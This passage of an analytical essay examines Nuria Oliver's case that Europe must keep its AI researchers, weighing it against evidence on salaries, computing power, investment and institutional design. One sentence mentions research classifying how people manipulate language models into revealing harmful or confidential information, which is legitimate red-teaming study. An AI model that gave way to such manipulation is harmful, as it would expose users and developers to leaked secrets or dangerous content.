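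Most of these subjects are harms that AI already causes or could cause with current technology. In 2024 the unit had eight projects, on cognitive biases, education, privacy, social media, fairness, explaining how models work, bias in language models for Valencian, and the ethics of language models in general. None was mainly about AI that helps someone make a weapon, or about AI agents that escape their developers' control. The term "humanity-centric" is broad enough to cover these dangers, so their absence is due to the unit's priorities rather than its definition.

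Some of the work could still be useful for more advanced AI. Julien Colin, a doctoral student, and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants found patterns spread over many neurons in a neural network easier to interpret than the behaviour of single neurons. Anyone who wants to check what a powerful model is doing also has to interpret its internals. Erik Derner, a postdoctoral researcher, has classified the ways people can manipulate language models into revealing harmful or confidential information.

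Oliver's essay suggests why the unit has these priorities. She writes that we need AI "to survive as a species", because it can help with climate change, ageing populations and chronic disease. She fears that millions of people will be left out, and that the changes AI brings won't be good for society unless people work to make them so. She does not mention that AI itself could threaten human survival. The omission is weak evidence of what she thinks now, since the essay is short, personal and from the foundation's early years.

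Oliver represents Spain on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, according to Fundación Banco Sabadell. The report reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. She also chaired the transparency working group for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That group dealt with what developers must disclose about their models, while other groups handled the most severe risks.

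## Why does Oliver say Europe must keep its AI researchers, and is she right?

Rules such as the EU's code of practice give Europe some influence over AI that American and Chinese companies build. Oliver also wants Europe to build more AI itself, and she thinks this depends above all on people. When AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación asked her how Europe could catch up with the United States and China, she said the best way was to stop the brain drain, the loss of trained researchers to employers in other countries.

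Her reasons come from interviews, articles she wrote with colleagues, and statements that ELLIS issued while she was its vice-president. Put together, they make this argument:

1. AI is changing the whole economy and society. The members of the ELLIS board wrote this in The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*. They thought AI could bring growth and help with climate change, pandemics and inequality.
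2. Whoever does the best research shapes AI. In ELLIS's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the network warned that Europe could become a "mere consumer" of technology that others had built around other values.
3. A few outstanding people decide where that research happens. In early 2025 Oliver, Schölkopf and LeCun, who then worked for Meta, published a newspaper article on the future of AI in Europe. According to ELLIS (2025), they argued that infrastructure isn't enough and that Europe must also commit to research and to recruiting talented people.
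4. Europe trains such people but keeps losing them, as Oliver told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación.
5. Europe should therefore start by creating conditions that make them stay or come. Oliver argued for this at the European Research Council in Brussels on 29 June 2026. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver brings ELLIS Europe’s vision of scientific excellence*, she presented ELLIS as a way to keep and attract outstanding researchers and to build a research system with many centres.

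The claim that a few people decide where research happens is a strong reading of the newspaper article, but the argument depends on a similar claim. Losing researchers would matter much less if Europe could easily replace them.

The board's article in The Conversation is mainly about risks and does not cover keeping researchers. The board members argued that worry about human extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination, false information and the concentration of power in a few companies. This focus on present harms is close to the Alicante unit's priorities, and the concern about concentrated power is relevant to the case for European research.

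### Competitiveness, independence and values

Oliver and ELLIS want strong AI research in Europe for three reasons, which they often run together. They want European companies to be competitive, they want Europe to depend less on foreign states and companies, and they want AI to reflect European values. In Brussels Oliver stressed competitiveness. In ELLIS's *Declaration* of September 2020, the network promised to maintain "European technological sovereignty" by investing in senior researchers, students and research sites. (A Valencian government official, not Oliver, signed for Alicante.)

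Keeping a researcher in Europe can serve only one of these aims. Suppose a Spanish computer scientist takes a job in the Paris office of an American company. She pays taxes in France and may later start a firm there, which helps competitiveness, but her employer still controls the models she works on. Upholding European values doesn't always require European researchers, either. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign systems sold in Europe, so lawmakers can demand more transparency from an American developer.

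Still, companies elsewhere are unlikely to prioritize some things that Europeans want. ELLIS's annual report for 2025 includes EuroLLM-22B, a language model that covers 24 EU languages. A model like this could be useful to speakers of smaller languages even if American models are better at most tasks.

### Who leaves Europe, and why

*The AI brain drain*, a Euronews article by Kiorri, cites a study that found Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States and nearly three times as many as China. But Europe loses more senior people than it gains. Most of those who leave go to the United States, Britain or the Gulf states. The figures cover engineers as well as researchers, but they support Oliver's claim that Europe is losing experienced people.

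The data give less support to the idea that Europe trained these researchers. On average, 57% of AI professionals in Europe took their first degree outside Europe. The corresponding figure for the United States is 38%. In Ireland, about 28% of AI professionals have a first degree from India. Many of the people who come to Europe later move on, often to America.

Kiorri also cites figures from Atomico, a venture capital firm, showing that Europe's net inflow of technology workers of all kinds halved from around 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024. More workers still arrived than left, although she presents the figures as a sign that Europe is losing talent. Europe was losing workers to the United States, Canada and Australia but gaining more from elsewhere.

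How many researchers Europe loses also depends on whether "Europe" means the EU or the wider area ELLIS covers. A researcher who moves from Munich to London leaves the EU but can stay in ELLIS, which has units in Britain and Switzerland.

The evidence is less clear for individual countries. The European Commission's *Shaping and strengthening European AI talent* lists France among the countries becoming hubs for AI talent, while Kiorri reports that France loses more AI professionals than it gains. Both could be right if France attracts many students and junior staff but loses people later in their careers.

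Pay is the most obvious reason to leave. AI jobs in the United States typically pay 30% to 70% more than comparable jobs in most of Europe. Experienced engineers in the United States often have base salaries of $140,000 to $210,000. Base salaries for senior engineers are $90,000 to $150,000 in western and northern Europe, and often well under $100,000 in the south and east. American employers also tend to offer more equity.

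The gap can be even wider in universities. Bruegel's *How much research talent could Europe grab from the US* (2025) reports that a top researcher at the University of California can earn between $500,000 and more than $1 million a year. The best-paid professors at the Complutense University in Madrid typically earn no more than €75,000. This compares two extremes, but it helps explain why Oliver wanted a foundation that could set its own salaries. Alicante's tight budget probably limits how far it can use that freedom to pay more.

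Researchers also leave because they want to work on the largest models, and the United States has most of the leading laboratories and computers. Founders leave because American investors are more willing to fund a young company's growth. Higher academic salaries in Europe would not solve either problem.

### What Europe offers them

In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million package to attract researchers in every field. It includes long-term grants from the European Research Council and doubles the extra money for researchers who relocate. A related programme helps pay to recruit top AI researchers from around the world and links their grants to long-term career prospects, according to Kiorri.

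The timing was good because the American government had cut research funding and was in conflict with several universities. In a Nature poll, three quarters of US-based respondents said they were considering leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, though, and many of those considering a move may never make one.

Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, tried to estimate how many researchers Europe might win back. In its sample of highly cited scientists working in the United States, 9.3% had at least one European degree. Among postdoctoral researchers at four elite universities, the share ranged from 7% at the University of Pennsylvania to 19% at Harvard. These figures cover all subjects, and someone who once studied in Europe may not want to return. In an older study that Bruegel cites, 64% of European economics students who took American doctorates stayed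 to work in the United States, while 24% went home. American graduates who wanted to move abroad favoured Britain and Canada, neither of which is in the EU.

ELLIS has little trouble attracting people at the start of their careers. ELLIS (2026) reports that applications to its doctoral and postdoctoral programme rose by 43% in 2025. The programme had 578 young researchers at the end of the year, according to ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS consolida su papel como red de paneuropea de excelencia en investigación* (2026). The programme admitted 103 doctoral students and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Every doctoral and postdoctoral researcher at the Alicante unit belongs to it, including people from China and India. Europe seems to lack places more than willing candidates at this career stage.

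Where they work afterwards is a harder test, and the closest evidence is indirect. The University of Amsterdam's *Recognizing Young AI Talent Excellence* (2025) describes a master's programme modelled on the ELLIS doctorate. More than 80% of its graduates have chosen careers in the European region, but the programme is small, with 11 graduates in the 2025 announcement, and they aren't compared with similar students who didn't take part. UKRO's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* reports that most holders of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships stay in Europe, though the fellowships cover every field of research.

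Some AI researchers do leave Europe. Zhijing Jin, who studies language models, was about to become an assistant professor in Toronto when ELLIS profiled her in July 2025 for a series about careers after the doctorate. One case can't show how often researchers leave, but hers is the kind of move that Oliver wants to make less common. Since Europe's net losses are among senior people, more doctoral places will help only if there are also good jobs for those who finish.

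### Do researchers matter more than computers and money?

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open*, Cyron and Jitsev see Europe's dependence on the two countries as a serious risk.

A lack of good science can't be the main reason for Europe's position. ELLIS members wrote or co-wrote 804 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 12.9% of all those accepted, and ELLIS doesn't include every good researcher in Europe. Europe does a good deal of excellent research and still doesn't produce the leading models, which is a problem for the claim that whoever does the best research shapes AI.

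Europe has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, puts the American share of the world's total at 70% and Europe's at 4%. Energy also costs European industry 1.5 to 3 times as much. Private investors put about $300 billion into AI in the United States between 2020 and 2024, against $62 billion in Europe, according to McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe’s AI adoption*.

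Money doesn't explain everything either. China had only $58 billion of private investment over the same period, slightly less than Europe, and far fewer AI professionals per head. That figure excludes state funding, and China's population is so large that its total number of AI professionals may be similar to Europe's. Even so, something other than private capital and the supply of trained people must account for part of the difference.

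Some economists think Europe's problem is the size of its market. In HEC Paris' *What Europe Lacks Is Not Money, but Political Courage* (2026), Antonin Bergeaud, André Loesekrug-Pietri and Jean Tirole argue that completing the single market and removing the barriers that stop firms growing matter more than extra funding. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) also blames a lack of scale and speed, and adds that European companies spend too much of their research money on established, middling technologies. If these critics are right, researchers leave largely because European companies can't grow large enough to offer them the best work.

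ELLIS replies that it takes skilled people to make good use of computers. When the European Commission announced plans in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, ELLIS welcomed the money but cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what a talented team can do. DeepSeek shows that good researchers can get more out of limited computing power, but it doesn't show that they can do without it. According to DW, the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion also puts a better research environment first, with more long-term funding, followed by more venture capital and pension funds.

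LeCun's career since then is better evidence for Oliver's view. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised €890 million in its first funding round, according to Knees and Holtermann's *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (2026). That is more than the whole Choose Europe package. The company is headquartered in Paris, so one outstanding researcher brought a great deal of capital to Europe. But few researchers are as famous as LeCun, and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that only about 40% of the investors are European.

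LeCun also thinks Europe can avoid a race it is losing. He considers large language models a dead end and is developing models of the physical world for robots and industry. Several European funders are backing alternatives too, according to Science|Business' *Europe funds AI alternatives to large language models*. If one of these alternatives worked with much less computing power, researchers would matter more than data centres. Funding them is a reasonable use of some research money, but a risky basis for a whole strategy, because language models have kept improving quickly.

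ELLIS itself doesn't think people are enough. In 2023 it wrote that the best performance required vast computing resources, and called Europe's lack of them urgent. The disagreement is therefore about what to pay for first. Oliver's conclusion is easy to defend if the conditions that keep researchers include powerful computers, investors and a large market, but then it no longer helps a government decide where to start. If she means that researchers should come before the rest, the evidence is against her, because many of them leave to get those things.

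She does have good reason to keep emphasising people, because the EU's largest new sums are for machines. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors each. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion, according to *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The public share is twenty times the Choose Europe budget, though this comparison leaves out the EU's ordinary research grants. A gigafactory without enough good researchers would be a poor use of the money.

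Her argument also assumes that people will keep doing most AI research. The more of this work AI systems can do, the more a country's research will depend on how much computing power it has to run them.

Campanella (2025), in *Europe's AI Strategy Must Prioritize Tech's Diffusion*, doubts that Europe needs to lead in research. He argues that it could still come out ahead by spreading AI through its economy, even if others make the breakthroughs. ELLIS responds that companies and public services adopt AI more easily when researchers who understand their needs are nearby. That may be true, but it supports having many competent researchers rather than a few outstanding ones. Campanella's plan could make Europe much more competitive, but it would do less for its independence, because Europe would still rely on others to develop the next model.

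### One laboratory or many?

Even people who agree that a large public effort is needed disagree about what form it should take. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a "CERN for AI" with €35 billion for computing over three years. That is nearly 200 times as much per year as all of ELLIS's units together had committed by 2023, although the units' money covers general research costs.

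In its 2023 statement, ELLIS opposed putting everything on one site. It argued that researchers should work close to the companies and citizens who will use AI, and that regional centres were the best way to attract and keep them. It predicted that one big site would absorb much of the EU's funding without attracting the talent, and that researchers at Europe's other good centres might then move overseas. ELLIS gave no evidence for this prediction. Its members have an interest in the outcome, because they work at the centres that would lose out.

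ELLIS conceded that developers couldn't split the training of a large model between distant sites, because the processors have to exchange data too quickly. So it asked for at least one large computing centre, which could be built wherever energy was cheap and sustainable. Researchers would use it remotely from their own cities, much as OpenAI's staff worked away from the company's computers.

This answers the objection about computing power fairly well but is less convincing about management. A leading company can put hundreds of people on one model under one budget, while a network of universities has to negotiate who does what. Kiorri mentions the same weakness, which is that few European institutions combine first-rate research, large-scale computing and a strong commercial side.

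Oliver's position may be less fixed than ELLIS's statement suggests. According to Unibo Magazine, she, Schölkopf and LeCun were among the contributors to a manifesto for a European Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, which scholars drew up at a meeting in Bologna. Pierluigi Contucci, one of the organisers, described the centre as a "cohesive institution" with a strong scientific core. In *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like*, Tremolada presents it as another attempt at a CERN for AI. He says earlier attempts failed because they lacked a headquarters, a common budget and unified governance, and he asks who would pay for this one.

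The meeting took place while LeCun was still at Meta, so it came before Oliver's appearance in Brussels, where she again argued for many centres. She may have gone back to her earlier view, but more likely she sees no conflict between the two. A compact centre could run the large projects while the units train people and work with local industry. In 2025 ELLIS still hoped to become something like CERN or EMBL, which is a single organisation with several sites.

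### American money and the charge of protectionism

American companies have supported ELLIS from the start, and a Meta employee helped Oliver make the case for European talent in 2025. ELLIS Alicante still named Intel among its main funders in July 2026. It is hard to see how a network can free Europe from American technology companies while taking their money.

The answer depends on whether the aim is competitiveness or independence. A gift from Intel that pays for a doctoral student in Alicante helps competitiveness, because it trains someone in Europe and, if the results are open, European firms can use them. But it can weaken independence, because a funder can stop paying, and a laboratory that needs its next grant may hesitate to criticise the company that gives it. More public money would reduce this problem. But Alicante's regional grants were so unreliable that refusing American gifts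 would probably have led to less research rather than more independent research.

Other critics call technological sovereignty protectionism in disguise. They fear that governments will use it to shield weak European companies from better foreign ones. The worry has become more practical since June 2026, when the Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty package", as La Grande Conversation reports.

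The charge doesn't fit ELLIS very well. Its president is an American who moved to Europe, it recruits students from around the world, and it has supported open letters asking the European Parliament to protect open-source AI, which people outside Europe can use too. Sovereignty in this sense means being able to choose between suppliers and to manage if one withdraws. Europe wouldn't have to make everything itself, and the gigafactories would probably run on American-designed processors.

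The objection is stronger when governments require their agencies to buy European AI. Such a rule could give a young company the customers it needs to grow and keep its researchers, but it could also leave hospitals and schools with worse software at a higher price and give European firms less reason to improve.
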